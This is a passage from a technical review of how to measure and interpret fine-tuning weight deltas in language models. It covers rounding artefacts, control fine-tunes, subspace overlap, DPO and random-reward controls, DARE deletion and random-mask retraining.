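*Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) proposes another property of the starting model that could make masks overlap. The diagonal Fisher value of a weight is the average squared derivative of the log-probability of the model's own answers:

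$$F_{ii} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The paper shows that a weight's Fisher value limits its expected gradient in both SFT and reinforcement learning, so weights with low Fisher values should receive small gradients in every run. The link between gradient size and visible weight changes is less direct with Adam, which mostly cancels differences in gradient size.

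Shiromani's experiments show that rounding can create an apparent link between weight updates and Fisher values. In SFT and DPO runs without fp32 master weights, the largest updates fell increasingly on weights with high Fisher values. At low learning rates, this alignment reached 5 to 14 times the level of a random delta with the same norm in each matrix, because only small weights could move. Runs with fp32 master weights did not show this alignment. Anyone who finds that update masks follow Fisher values should repeat the comparison within magnitude bins or on fp32 deltas.

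### Changes that seem to concentrate in certain layers

The same problems arise when researchers claim that fine-tuning mainly changes certain layers or modules. In this example, two matrices have shapes found in Llama-3-8B but invented weight magnitudes. Training moved every weight in both by a random amount of typical size 0.00002, about what the noise formula gives for 400 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

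| | Key matrix | Feed-forward matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4,096 × 14,336 |
| Weight magnitude | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Typical movement per weight | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Frobenius norm of the delta | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Relative norm | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Share of weights changed in bf16 | 45% | 0.2% |

The feed-forward and key matrices moved by the same amount per weight, but other measures make one look more changed than the other. The feed-forward matrix changed almost four times as much by Frobenius norm, only because it has fourteen times as many weights. The key matrix changed four times as much by relative norm, because its weights are smaller, and about 200 times as much by the share of visible changes. A claim about where training acted has to start from the movement per weight.

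Matrix size is the easiest difference to correct for. Dividing the Frobenius norm of a matrix's delta by the square root of its number of entries gives the root-mean-square change per weight. For counts of changed weights, the correction is to compare each module's share of the changes with its share of the parameters. Feed-forward matrices hold about 81% of the weights in a Llama-3-8B block, so finding 81% of the changes there is not evidence of localisation.

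Comparing the sparsity of layers within the same magnitude bins corrects for weight scale. Without this correction, normalisation layers can look unchanged just because their weights are large. Mukherjee and colleagues found that changes were spread evenly across layers and matrices, with normalisation layers the only exception.

A cutoff based on each matrix's own weight scale can also fail. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counted a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its original matrix. No weight passed in either of two reinforcement learning runs, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA. For a matrix with a standard deviation of 0.015, the cutoff is 0.00015, more than seven times the typical movement in the table above. The guide suggests ranking weights by how far they moved and taking the top 5%, 10% or 30% instead. The ranking has to cover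 the whole model to show localisation, because taking the top 10% of every matrix would give all matrices the same density.

The correction for gradient scale depends on the optimizer. With plain SGD, a layer whose gradients are ten times larger moves ten times as far, and the size of a layer's gradients can depend on the scale of its inputs as well as on the task. Dividing each layer's movement by its typical gradient size removes this effect. Adam already does this division during training, so repeating it would make layers with small gradients seem to have moved unusually far. Under Adam, the movement per weight should be about the same in every layer that uses the same learning rate, unless gradients in some layers are more consistent from step to step.

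These corrections could change the interpretation of a result in *Sparsity Curse* (2026). The paper compared RLVR and SFT models with 7 billion weights and found that the amount of change was fairly steady across the middle layers. SFT changed the output head substantially, while RLVR did not. The paper attributes this difference to SFT's need to fit the labels. But it used an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁵ on bf16 weights, so the result could also reflect larger weights in the head combined with RLVR's smaller steps. The paper's explanation would have much stronger support if the ratio of fp32 movement per weight in the head to that in the other layers were much higher for SFT than for RLVR at the same learning rate and number of steps.

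## Running control fine-tunes on unrelated, scrambled or mislabelled data

Matching weights by magnitude removes patterns that come from the starting model. The remaining patterns could still appear after any fine-tuning, even on data that don't teach the model to follow instructions. For example, a stable rank far below that of noise is evidence about instruction tuning only if control fine-tunes on other data lack it.

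### Designing the control

The control uses the same starting checkpoint, optimizer, learning-rate schedule, weight decay, number format and trainable layers as the fine-tune under study. Only the data differ, because training settings also leave traces in the weights. According to Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, much of the work on predicting a model's properties from its weights has focused on recovering training hyperparameters and test performance.

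The amount of training is harder to match because datasets have examples of different lengths. In Altaf's runs, instruction examples averaged about 180 tokens and Python sequences about 480, so the same number of tokens gave the code run 680 optimizer steps instead of 1,840. He ran code once with tokens matched and once with steps matched. Packing several short examples into each sequence would match both.

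Every condition needs at least two runs with different seeds and data samples, because a difference between conditions has to be larger than the gap between runs of the same condition before it can count as an effect of the data. Error bars calculated over the layers of one run can't replace the second run.

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | Ordinary language or code | Instructions and answers |
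| Scrambled words | Words and their frequencies | Word order and meaning |
| Half-swapped preferences | Prompts and both answers | Any consistent preference |
| Random rewards | Prompts and the model's own answers | The link between reward and correctness |

Testing the control model's behaviour is also worthwhile, because a control that learned the skill by accident would resemble the real run for that reason, rather than because fine-tuning on any data produces similar weight changes.

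### Instructions, Wikipedia and code

Altaf trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M on Wikipedia articles, Python files, and the same Wikipedia articles with each document's words shuffled, as well as on instructions from the Alpaca-cleaned dataset. Each of the three passes covered about 1.7 to 1.9 million tokens, except in the step-matched code runs. No run used weight decay. The stable ranks below are shares of full rank.

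| Training data | Qwen: stable rank | Qwen: energy in top direction | SmolLM2: stable rank | SmolLM2: energy in top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (SFT) | 0.097 | 4.2% | 0.025 | 8.3% |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 4.0% | 0.020 | 9.6% |
| Code, tokens matched | 0.094 | 3.8% | 0.034 | 5.5% |
| Code, steps matched | 0.114 | – | 0.042 | – |
| Wikipedia, words scrambled | 0.042 | 9.0% | 0.009 | 21.0% |
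| Random matrix | 0.436 | 0.6% | 0.354 | 0.5% |

On Qwen, the stable ranks for instructions, Wikipedia and token-matched code differ by at most 0.004, and all the confidence intervals for the differences include zero. Repeating a run with another seed changed its stable rank by up to 0.0014. On SmolLM2, the data did affect the stable rank. Code gave the least concentrated of these deltas and Wikipedia the most, with differences far larger than the 0.0003 between seeds. But instruction tuning fell between the two, so we can't identify it from its stable rank.

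Training on code for 1,820 steps instead of 680 raised Qwen's stable rank by 0.020, five times the gap between training on instructions and training on Wikipedia. A researcher who compared an instruction-tuned model only with a control trained for much less or more time could therefore find a difference due only to training length.

Averages over all matrices could hide a signature in one type of matrix. For Qwen, the instruction run was outside the range of the Wikipedia and token-matched code runs in five of the seven matrix types. In the value matrices, for example, its stable rank was 0.251, compared with 0.227 and 0.243. About five of seven would be expected by chance, because any one of three interchangeable runs would be the highest or lowest two thirds of the time. For SmolLM2, the instruction run was within the range in all seven types.

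These results are limited because both models are small and Altaf did not repeat the scrambled and step-matched runs. The instruction run also computed its loss only on the answers, while the controls used every token, so fewer tokens contributed to its loss even though all the runs processed the same amount of text. One extra instruction run with the loss applied to the whole example would show whether this matters.

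### Scrambled text

The scrambled articles produced the most concentrated deltas in both models, in every type of matrix and every quarter of the network. A low stable rank therefore does not by itself show that training made a small, targeted change, since a model can learn little from scrambled text beyond word frequencies. Qwen's average training loss was 5.4 on the scrambled articles, compared with 2.2 on the intact ones.

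Altaf tested whether the delta mainly pushed the model towards frequent words. He took the strongest output direction in each down projection, calculated which tokens it would make more likely, and compared this with how often those tokens occurred in the training data. In the last third of Qwen's layers, the average correlation was 0.33 for scrambled text, 0.25 for instructions, 0.19 for code and 0.09 for Wikipedia. About 5% of random directions exceed 0.19. Instruction tuning showed much of the same correlation, so word frequency doesn't explain why scrambled text stands out, and the cause is still unknown.

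### Comparing directions with singular-subspace overlap

Two deltas can have the same stable rank but act in unrelated directions. Singular-subspace overlap compares their strongest directions. Let the columns of U_A and U_B be the top k left singular vectors of two deltas, which are the output directions of length one that each delta affects most. The overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert U_A^{\top} U_B \rVert_F^2}{k}$$

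The overlap between the two sets of directions is 1 if they span the same subspace and 0 if every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other. If they share eight of 16 directions and the rest are at right angles, the overlap is 0.5.

By symmetry, a random unit vector in m dimensions has an expected squared component of 1/m along any given direction, so its projection onto a k-dimensional subspace has an expected squared length of k/m. Averaging over the k vectors in U_A leaves this unchanged, so unrelated subspaces have an expected overlap of k/m.

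Altaf used k = 16. For Qwen, chance overlap ranges from 0.003 in the gate and up projections, which have 4,864 output dimensions, to 0.125 in the key and value matrices, which have 128. The average over the seven matrix types is about 0.04. A raw overlap of 0.12 would be close to chance in a key matrix but about 36 times chance in a gate matrix.

| Pair of runs | Qwen | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, two seeds | 0.32 | 0.51 |
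| Wikipedia, two seeds | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Code, two seeds | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Instructions and code | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia and code | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia and scrambled Wikipedia | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Chance | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Runs on the same kind of data overlap more than runs on different data, so the data affect the directions of the weight deltas. Altaf concludes that the data affect the directions more than the shape. This fits Qwen well, where stable rank differs little between datasets. It is less clear for SmolLM2, where stable rank is 70% higher for code than for Wikipedia and barely varies between seeds. The comparison is also loose, because overlap, which measures direction, and stable rank, which measures shape, have no common scale.

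Fine-tunes on unrelated data still overlap at several times the chance level of 0.04. If two instruction-tuned versions of Qwen had an overlap of 0.30, the relevant baseline would be the 0.20 to 0.22 overlap between fine-tunes on instructions and on other text, which already accounts for about two thirds of the excess over chance. Comparing 0.30 with chance alone would overstate the evidence for an instruction-following subspace.

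### Swapped preference labels

Altaf's control for preference training kept the text the same and removed only the preference signal. He ran DPO on his instruction-tuned Qwen model, using 10,000 answer pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. In the control, he swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs.

| Measurement | DPO | DPO, second seed | Half-swapped DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
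| Preferred answer favoured on held-out pairs | 65% | 74% | 51% |
| Stable rank | 0.053 | 0.054 | 0.055 |
| Overlap with the first DPO run | – | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Only the real runs learned the preferences, but their deltas look almost the same as those of the control runs and have equal norms. We cannot tell from these measurements alone which model learned anything from the labels.

The DPO loss helps to explain why. For one pair it is

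$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}}$$

where d is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and β is a constant. At the start d is zero. Swapping the labels turns d into −d and reverses the gradient, so with a random half of the pairs swapped, the gradients average out to about zero. But each pair's gradient still lies along the same line. Overlap can't detect the reversal, because ΔW and −ΔW have exactly the same singular subspaces. Even a model trained to prefer every rejected answer could have a high overlap with the real one. The cosine between the deltas keeps the sign and would be a useful addition.

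Preference learning was also weak. An unchanged model has a DPO loss of ln 2, or 0.693, and the average training loss in the real runs was 0.69 and 0.70. The norm of the deltas from these runs is close to what gradient noise alone would produce at this learning rate and number of steps. The consistent part of the delta, which may be what changed the model's preferences, could therefore be too small to affect measures dominated by the rest. Averaging deltas from several seeds would make this part easier to see by partly cancelling the independent noise.

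Another weakness is that the control used the same 10,000 pairs as the first DPO run, with the same labels on half of them, while the second seed used a different sample. Sharing text should raise the overlap and losing the preference should lower it, so 0.27 and 0.28 could be close because the two effects offset each other. A half-swapped run on the second sample would separate them. Altaf used only one model, so the finding also needs testing on a larger base model and with stronger preference training.

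### Random rewards in reinforcement learning

The corresponding control for RLVR assigns rewards at random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) analyses such training for methods that sample a group of answers to each problem and rescale the rewards within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{S_r}$$

Here r̄ is the group's average reward and S_r is its standard deviation. As long as the rewards in a group are not all equal, the rescaled values have the same spread whether the rewards come from a checker or a coin toss. The gradients can therefore be about as large as in real training. But a random reward is independent of the answer, so the expected gradient is zero for freshly sampled answers, before any clipping of the updates.

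That makes random rewards a good test of the claims about subnetworks. One could run RLVR twice with real rewards and twice with random ones, keep fp32 master weights, and compare update sparsity, masks and directions. If the random-reward deltas are just as sparse and change the same weights, those patterns don't come from learning to solve the problems. The rotation experiment by Zhu and colleagues varied the starting weights and didn't answer this question. There seems to be no published comparison of deltas from real and random rewards.

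If the control model's accuracy also improves, finding similar deltas in both models does not show that the pattern is unrelated to better performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* describes conflicting findings on training with random rewards, including large gains on a mathematics benchmark for Qwen-Math models.

### Classifiers that recover the training objective

Some studies do find information about the training task in weight deltas. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained classifiers on their norms, singular values and singular directions. The most informative comparison is between two sets of DPO adapters, one trained to prefer the more harmful answer in each pair and the other to prefer the less helpful answer. A classifier perfectly separated the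 test adapters from these two sets.

Learning rate and norm can't explain this result. Both sets used the same learning rate, batch size and range of step counts, and their norms had the same profile at equal step counts. In a pilot with six adapters, features based only on size failed to separate the two objectives. In the main classifier, features comparing singular directions had, on average, ten times the weight of spectral-shape features and thirty times the weight of size features.

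The perfect score is less impressive because the test for these two objectives used only five adapters. If three belonged to one objective and two to the other, a random ranking would separate them perfectly one time in ten. A principal component analysis of the full deltas provides stronger evidence. Its leading component, which explained 20.6% of the variance, separated the objectives completely and was unrelated to the number of steps.

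The result still does not establish that the deltas reveal the objective. The harmlessness and helpfulness pairs contain different prompts and answers, so the classifier may be recognising the subject matter. All the DPO runs also used 200 examples and the same seed. At eight examples per step, 2,000 steps are 80 passes over the data. If each objective had only one set of 200 examples, its adapters were hardly independent, and the classifier may have learned to recognise those examples. The missing controls are runs on new samples for each objective, and DPO runs on the same harmlessness pairs with either the original labels or half of them swapped.

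Paul's separation of "healthy" from "drifted" adapters has a larger confound. The healthy adapters came from SFT and most of the drifted ones from DPO, and the paper lists a learning rate only for DPO. A perfect score could therefore mean that the classifier detects DPO rather than drift. Paul also tested the classifier on adapters made by inserting a steering direction directly. These adapters could no longer write coherent text, but the classifier rated every one of them as healthier than every DPO adapter.

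Paul also reports a rank correlation of 0.72 between the classifier's drift score and harmful compliance, but notes that it comes mainly from the difference between healthy and DPO adapters. Among the harmlessness adapters, the norm of the delta predicted compliance almost perfectly. The norm and compliance both rose with the number of training steps, so the step count alone would have predicted compliance about as well.

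Paul's results are compatible with Altaf's. In Paul's early tests, the norm, effective rank and stable rank after 600 DPO steps were within 4% of the healthy average, although behaviour had changed most. These whole-model summaries missed a difference that features of individual layers and directions could detect. *Spectral Surgery* (2026) supports the same conclusion for LoRA. In some projections the learned directions were relatively stable and matched the task, while randomly reweighting the singular values occasionally improved the model.

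A crossed design, which tests every combination of the factors, can separate the influences that Paul's comparison mixes. *Domain Arithmetic* (2026) compared updates to robot models trained on four tasks in each of four environments. Updates for the same task had similar directions across environments, and updates for the same environment were only slightly more alike than others. The equivalent for Paul's experiment would train on every combination of pair subject and preference direction.

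#### Shared training history

Deltas can also look similar because they are measured from the wrong starting point. *ACLArena* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on four domains in sequence. Deltas from the original base had high cosines between some domains because each later delta includes all the earlier training. Even if the four stages made equally large, orthogonal changes, the deltas after the third and fourth stages would have a cosine of 0.87. When *ACLArena* measured each stage from its own starting checkpoint, the cosines were at most 0.004 in absolute value. A cosine of 0.004 would still be hundreds of times the typical magnitude for two random vectors with 8 billion entries, so nearly orthogonal changes may still be related.

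Rounding can also hide similarity between deltas. *Sparsity Curse* found that SFT models changed along shared principal directions while RL models did not. RL deltas are usually smaller, so independent bf16 errors can make up a larger share of them. If these errors made up half the squared norm of each of two deltas, the measured cosine would be half the true one. Comparing fp32 deltas, or rounding SFT deltas after shrinking them to the same norm as the RL deltas, would test whether the difference between SFT and RL is real.

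Weights may also be the wrong place to look for what tasks have in common. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) measured how fine-tuning changed the match between images and text prompts in six models on eight tasks. The average cosine similarity between these changes was 0.473 for different models trained on the same task, compared with 0.227 for one model trained on different tasks. The first figure would be hard to interpret without the second as a control.

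### Subspaces shared by unrelated tasks

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the much broader claim that networks of one architecture converge to the same low-dimensional subspaces, whatever their task or initialisation. They base this on an analysis of more than 1,200 models, and write on the project page that "architecture dictates geometry more than data does".

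Their largest language-model test used 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct, each trained on a different task. For each layer, they stacked the rows of all the adapters' A matrices, did the same for B, and looked for common directions. Most of the variance was in 16 or fewer directions. Adapters projected onto these directions still worked, including on tasks left out of the analysis. Adapters projected onto the leftover directions performed far worse.

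This is evidence about the stored factors, not ΔW. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that for any invertible matrix R,

$$BA = (BR)(R^{-1}A)$$

so different factors can give the same delta. The starting values could matter too. LoRA normally starts with B at zero and A random. These adapters have rank 16, so if all 500 runs started from the same random A, the stack would have at most 16 directions before training began. Comparing each trained A with its initial value, or repeating the analysis on ΔW, would test this.

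"The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis" analysed the complete weights of 50 fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B models. Its method subtracts an average for each feature, which leaves most of the base matrix in place. The paper notes that subtracting a separate average for each weight would remove the base. When a delta's norm is 5% of the base's, the base supplies about 99.7% of the fine-tuned model's squared norm. A few directions could therefore explain most of the variance in all 50 models simply because they share a base. Adding 50 random deltas with the same norms as the real ones to that base and repeating the analysis would provide the missing baseline.

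A commenter on Hacker News (2025) raised a similar objection, that the transformer results depend on fine-tuning from a shared initialisation, and attributed the results for convolutional networks to their built-in preference for local patterns. Some of Kaushik and colleagues' experiments do avoid a shared initialisation. For nine image classifiers trained from scratch, a subspace built without the target model and holding 80% of the variance gave an average accuracy of 77.9%, compared with 81.0% for the original models. At 60% of the variance, accuracy fell to 56.7%. These results are about trained networks, so they don't show that fine-tuning deltas share a subspace. Kaushik and colleagues leave experiments that isolate individual factors to future work.

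Other papers make more cautious claims. *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a common subspace only for similar tasks and modalities on one pretrained model. *Position* (2026), which argues for treating weights as a type of data that models can generate, calls the evidence for shared subspaces "still preliminary".

If unrelated tasks do share a subspace, finding one delta inside it is not evidence about that delta's task. The information would have to be in how strongly the delta uses each shared direction, or in the part outside the subspace. With the shared output directions as the columns of U_S, that part is

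$$\Delta W_{\text{unique}} = \Delta W - U_S U_S^{\top}\,\Delta W$$

*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) splits deltas in a similar way and defines "shared" relative to a chosen pool of tasks, so the result depends on the pool. If every control taught mathematics, for example, the directions used for mathematics would count as shared and be removed from the result.

*The Reference Matters* (2026) provides some evidence that a better reference helps. It predicts properties of fine-tuned vision models from their weights, and it was more accurate for three model families when its learned reference started from the average fine-tuned weights instead of the pretrained ones. That average includes changes common to the whole collection. The equivalent for instruction tuning is to train several controls with the same recipe on varied text, average all but at least one of their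 deltas, and subtract that average from both the instruction delta and the held-out control. If the held-out control then looks as distinctive as the instruction delta, the remaining pattern isn't specific to instructions.

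## Testing sparse and low-rank parts by removing, keeping or retraining them

A delta can differ from every control delta in ways unrelated to what the model learned. Interventions test more directly whether part of a delta reflects what the model learned, by changing that part and measuring how well the model then performs.

Suppose S is the part under study, such as the largest entries or the strongest singular directions, and R is the rest, so that ΔW = S + R. A researcher can keep only S and run the model with W + S, or remove S and run it with W + R. Retraining starts again from W and lets only the weights or directions in S change. For the first test, a useful summary is the share of the fine-tuning gain that survives:

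$$\text{recovery} = \frac{a(W+S)-a(W)}{a(W+\Delta W)-a(W)}$$

Here a is the score on a task. The formula is useful only for tasks where fine-tuning raised the score by much more than the sampling error. Post-training raised Qwen3-0.6B's GSM8K accuracy by only five points, and either score could be off by about 2.6 points, so a recovery calculated from that gap would be unreliable.

### Controls for size and number of entries

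Selecting the largest entries also selects a large share of the norm. If a delta's entries follow a normal distribution, the largest 10% hold 44% of its energy, whereas a random 10% hold only 10%. A fair test therefore compares several versions:

| Version of the delta | Entries kept | Energy | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest entries | 10% | 44% | 66% |
| Random entries, equal number | 10% | 10% | 32% |
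| Random entries, equal norm | 44% | 44% | 66% |
| Whole delta × 0.66 | 100% | 44% | 66% |

If the largest tenth of the entries beats a random tenth, that shows little, because the largest tenth has twice the norm. If it also beats random entries of equal norm, the choice of entries matters. Scaling down the whole delta tests whether the model works as well with a smaller delta. The best scaling factor may not be the one that matches the norm, so several are worth trying.

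For singular directions, the random version keeps randomly chosen directions from the delta, either the same number or enough to match the energy. Running R alone is also important. If W + S and W + R both perform like the full model, the delta is redundant, and S is not the only part that stores the skill.

### Random deletion

DARE ("drop and rescale") is the best-known demonstration of such redundancy. In *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), Yu and colleagues deleted a fraction p of a delta's entries at random and divided the rest by 1 − p. At p = 0.9, each surviving entry becomes ten times as large. According to *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024), DARE can remove 90% or even 99% of a delta without hurting performance.

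Rescaling keeps the average output the same, but individual outputs vary with the random draw. One output of the delta is a sum of contributions a, each an entry times an input value. The typical relative error after deletion is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\;\cdot\;\frac{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}}{\left|\sum_j a_j\right|}$$

At 90% deletion the first factor is 3. For 4,096 contributions of equal size a, the result depends on how far their signs agree:

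| Signs of the contributions | Sum | Typical error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 4,096a | 192a | 5% |
| 60% positive, 40% negative | 819a | 192a | 23% |
| Random | about 64a | 192a | about 300% |

A rank-one delta produces full agreement for an input along its own direction. More generally, for an input along the delta's strongest direction, with its values spread evenly, the relative error is about 3√(stable rank/n), where n is the number of columns. At a stable rank of 8% of n, close to the average for Qwen3-8B, the error is already about 85%.

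Individual outputs of a real delta can therefore be badly wrong after deletion. The loss is less affected because, to first order, the delta's effect on it is a sum over every weight. With 7 billion weights, the typical error in this sum is 0.4%, even if the terms cancel until 1% of their total size remains. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* similarly uses the law of large numbers to explain DARE.

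This explanation also limits what DARE can show. If one random tenth of the delta works because it is a good sample of the whole, the other nine tenths should work about equally well. Good performance after random deletion is evidence that the delta is redundant, but it doesn't show where in the network the change took place.

Some of the evidence for DARE needs a better baseline. With 90% of the delta deleted, the cosine between the model's token embeddings before and after deletion stayed above 0.95 in every layer. A cosine of 0.95 still allows an error a third as long as the embedding. The fine-tuned model's embeddings should also be compared with those of the base model, which has none of the delta. If that cosine were also 0.95, a high cosine after deletion would not be evidence that the delta's effect had survived.

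*Language Models are Super Mario* tests deletion without rescaling, which shrinks the delta's average effect to a tenth when 90% of its entries are deleted (p = 0.9). Scores on mathematics problems and grammar judgements were usually worse than with rescaling, and the gap grew with p. Most of the delta's entries could therefore be deleted, but only if most of its overall strength was preserved.

#### Where random deletion fails

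Deleting and rescaling is the same as adding random noise to the full delta. The noise has √(p/(1−p)) times the delta's norm, which is three times at 90% deletion and ten times at 99%. Its first-order effect on the loss averages out, but the second-order effect does not:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{extra loss}] \approx \frac12\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i H_{ii}\,\delta_i^2$$

where δ is an entry of the delta and H is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Doubling the delta quadruples the extra loss, and going from 90% to 99% deletion multiplies it by 11.

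DARE should therefore fail on large deltas. Gaussian noise with the same norm as the delta was enough to ruin Qwen3-0.6B. DARE at 90% would add noise with three times that norm, so it should ruin the model too if the two kinds of noise act alike. Qwen2.5-1.5B has a much smaller instruct delta, and the noise from DARE at 90% would be only 3.6% of the size of its weights. If a model still works after DARE, that is partly a sign that its delta is small.

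Merging several fine-tuned models is a harder test of a delta, because it has to work alongside the others. *Sparsity Curse* found that standard merging methods worked well for SFT models but severely degraded RLVR models, even though the RLVR deltas were nearly orthogonal. This is the opposite of what one might expect if RLVR trained separate modules, since sparse deltas would then combine easily. Nearly orthogonal changes can still interfere. Random noise, for example, is nearly orthogonal to a trained delta, but adding it can damage the model.

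Averaging two models also halves each delta. A control would run each model with only its own delta, at half strength. If a model already fails in that test, interference is not the cause. *Sparsity Curse* proposes a merging method that uses Fisher values to resolve conflicts between overlapping updates, then takes magnitude into account when deleting entries and rescales the rest. It did substantially better than existing methods on mathematics and code. This suggests that the choice of entries matters more for RLVR models than DARE's success would imply, but the method changes the conflict rule as well as the deletion rule, so the gain may come from either.

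### Retraining the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues tested their subnetworks by retraining them. They took the update mask from the end of a full run, then repeated the training from the starting model with the same data, settings and number of steps, but set the gradient to zero for every weight outside the mask.

| | DPO | PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| Weights matching the full run within 10⁻⁵ | 94.0% | 90.5% |
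| Weights matching the full run within 10⁻⁴ | 100% | 100% |
| Average score, full training | 40.3% | 69.8% |
| Average score, masked training | 41.9% | 72.2% |

The DPO scores are averages over five reasoning tests, and the PRIME score is for the 500 problems of MATH500. Masked training matched or beat full training on every test. The 2.4-point gain on MATH500 is 12 problems, well within sampling error, so it is safest to conclude only that masking did no harm. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that training the subnetwork alone nearly reproduces the fully trained model in both parameter values and accuracy.

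The agreement between weights overstates how closely the trained weights match, because weights outside the mask keep their starting values in both models and so agree automatically. If the full DPO run left 81.4% of the weights unchanged, as in the released Tulu 8B model, those weights would account for 81.4 of the 94.0 percentage points of agreement, and about two thirds of the remaining weights would match. If the full PRIME run left 77.0% unchanged, as in its released model, 59% of the remaining weights would match.

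The 100% agreement is even weaker evidence. Both runs used a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so a weight needs about 200 full-sized steps in one direction to move by 10⁻⁴. In the noise model, 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate would move it by about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The starting model might also match the fully trained one almost everywhere at this tolerance, but nobody appears to have published that comparison.

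Rounding could explain even the close match inside the mask. During the full run, most weights outside the mask never changed in bf16, the format the model computes with. Freezing them barely changes the computation, so the gradients for the other weights barely change either. The masked run should then follow the full run closely whether or not the mask marks a functional subnetwork. Some differences would remain, for example from weights that changed during the full run and later returned to their old values.

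The experiment shows that the frozen weights did not need to change. To show that the selected weights are special, it would need a comparison with random masks that select as many entries in each matrix.

### Random masks

Experiments on SFT suggest that such masks could do well. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, trained random sets of weights in three OPT models, an older family of open language models. They used 1,000 examples for each of eleven language tasks and masked only the query and value matrices, leaving all other matrices frozen. The average scores were:

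| Share of weights trained | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62.4 | 70.2 | 75.8 |
| 0.1% | 62.1 | 70.9 | 75.8 |
| 0.01% | 60.6 | 70.3 | 76.1 |
| 0.001% | 57.0 | 66.7 | 75.2 |

The small datasets probably helped the random masks. When Xu and Zhang trained OPT-1.3B on the whole of MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, full fine-tuning scored 81.2%. Training a random 0.1% of the weights scored 80.1%, and training a random 0.001% scored 72.2%.

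*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* extended the test to RLVR. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics with 20 random masks, each leaving 1% of the weights trainable, and nearly all matched or beat full training. The masks overlapped no more than chance predicts, so no particular set of weights was necessary. Random masks also did better than training 1% of the weights in only the first or last layer. Performance stayed close to full training when as few as about 0.05% of the weights were trained, but fell sharply at 0.01%.

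These runs lasted only 100 to 150 steps on models with at most 1.5 billion weights, and masked training collapsed more often than full training. The learning rate was also 100 times higher for the 1% masks (10⁻⁴) than for full training (10⁻⁶).

#### Why sparse masks need higher learning rates

If Adam moves each trained weight by about the learning rate η and in the right direction, the loss falls at each step by roughly

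$$\eta \sum_{i \in M} |g_i|$$

where M is the mask and g the gradient. A random 1% mask includes about 1% of this sum, so it needs 100 times the learning rate to make the same progress. That is exactly the ratio in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*. The best learning rates that Xu and Zhang found for CIFAR-10, an image-classification dataset, follow the same rule:

| Share of weights trained | Best learning rate | Share × learning rate |
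|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1% | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.01% | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁵ |

Training 1% of the weights with a step size a hundred times larger makes the norm of each step ten times as large as when training all the weights. This fits Xu and Zhang's finding that sparser masks lead to solutions further from the starting weights. A sparser delta can therefore be larger than a denser one, even when the two models perform equally well.

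*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* argues instead that RLVR limits how far the model's behaviour can move at each step, so only a few directions matter and a random mask can reach all of them. It estimates about 44 such directions for Qwen2.5-0.5B on a name-sorting task. But performance deteriorated with 0.01% masks, which left about 49,000 weights trainable, over a thousand times the estimate. Those masks also used a learning rate only 1,000 times the full-training rate, a tenth of what the rule above requires. Slow progress could therefore account for some of the deterioration, unless higher rates would have made training unstable.

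A random-mask control for Mukherjee's experiment should tune the learning rate separately for each mask. At the original rate, training a random fifth of the weights would make only about a fifth of the progress per step, so a poor score would not show that the original subnetwork is special. If random masks match the original subnetwork's score after tuning, that subnetwork is sufficient for learning the task but not unique.

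### Principal and non-principal masks

Zhu and colleagues chose masks from the pretrained weights before any RLVR, which avoids using the result of a full run to select the weights. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Weights trained | Share of linear layers | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
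| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Low-magnitude | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal or low-magnitude | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Non-principal weights scored about 1.5 points higher than an equal number of principal weights at both times. The mask that combined non-principal and low-magnitude weights also came closest to full training in how far it moved the model's output probabilities from those of the starting model. Zhu and colleagues concluded that RLVR learns mainly through these weights.

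Rounding would produce much of the same ranking, because principal weights tend to be large. Training only principal weights could be slow because most of the updates are lost to rounding when the model runs. Comparing masks with the same distribution of weight magnitudes, or running the model in fp32, would test this.

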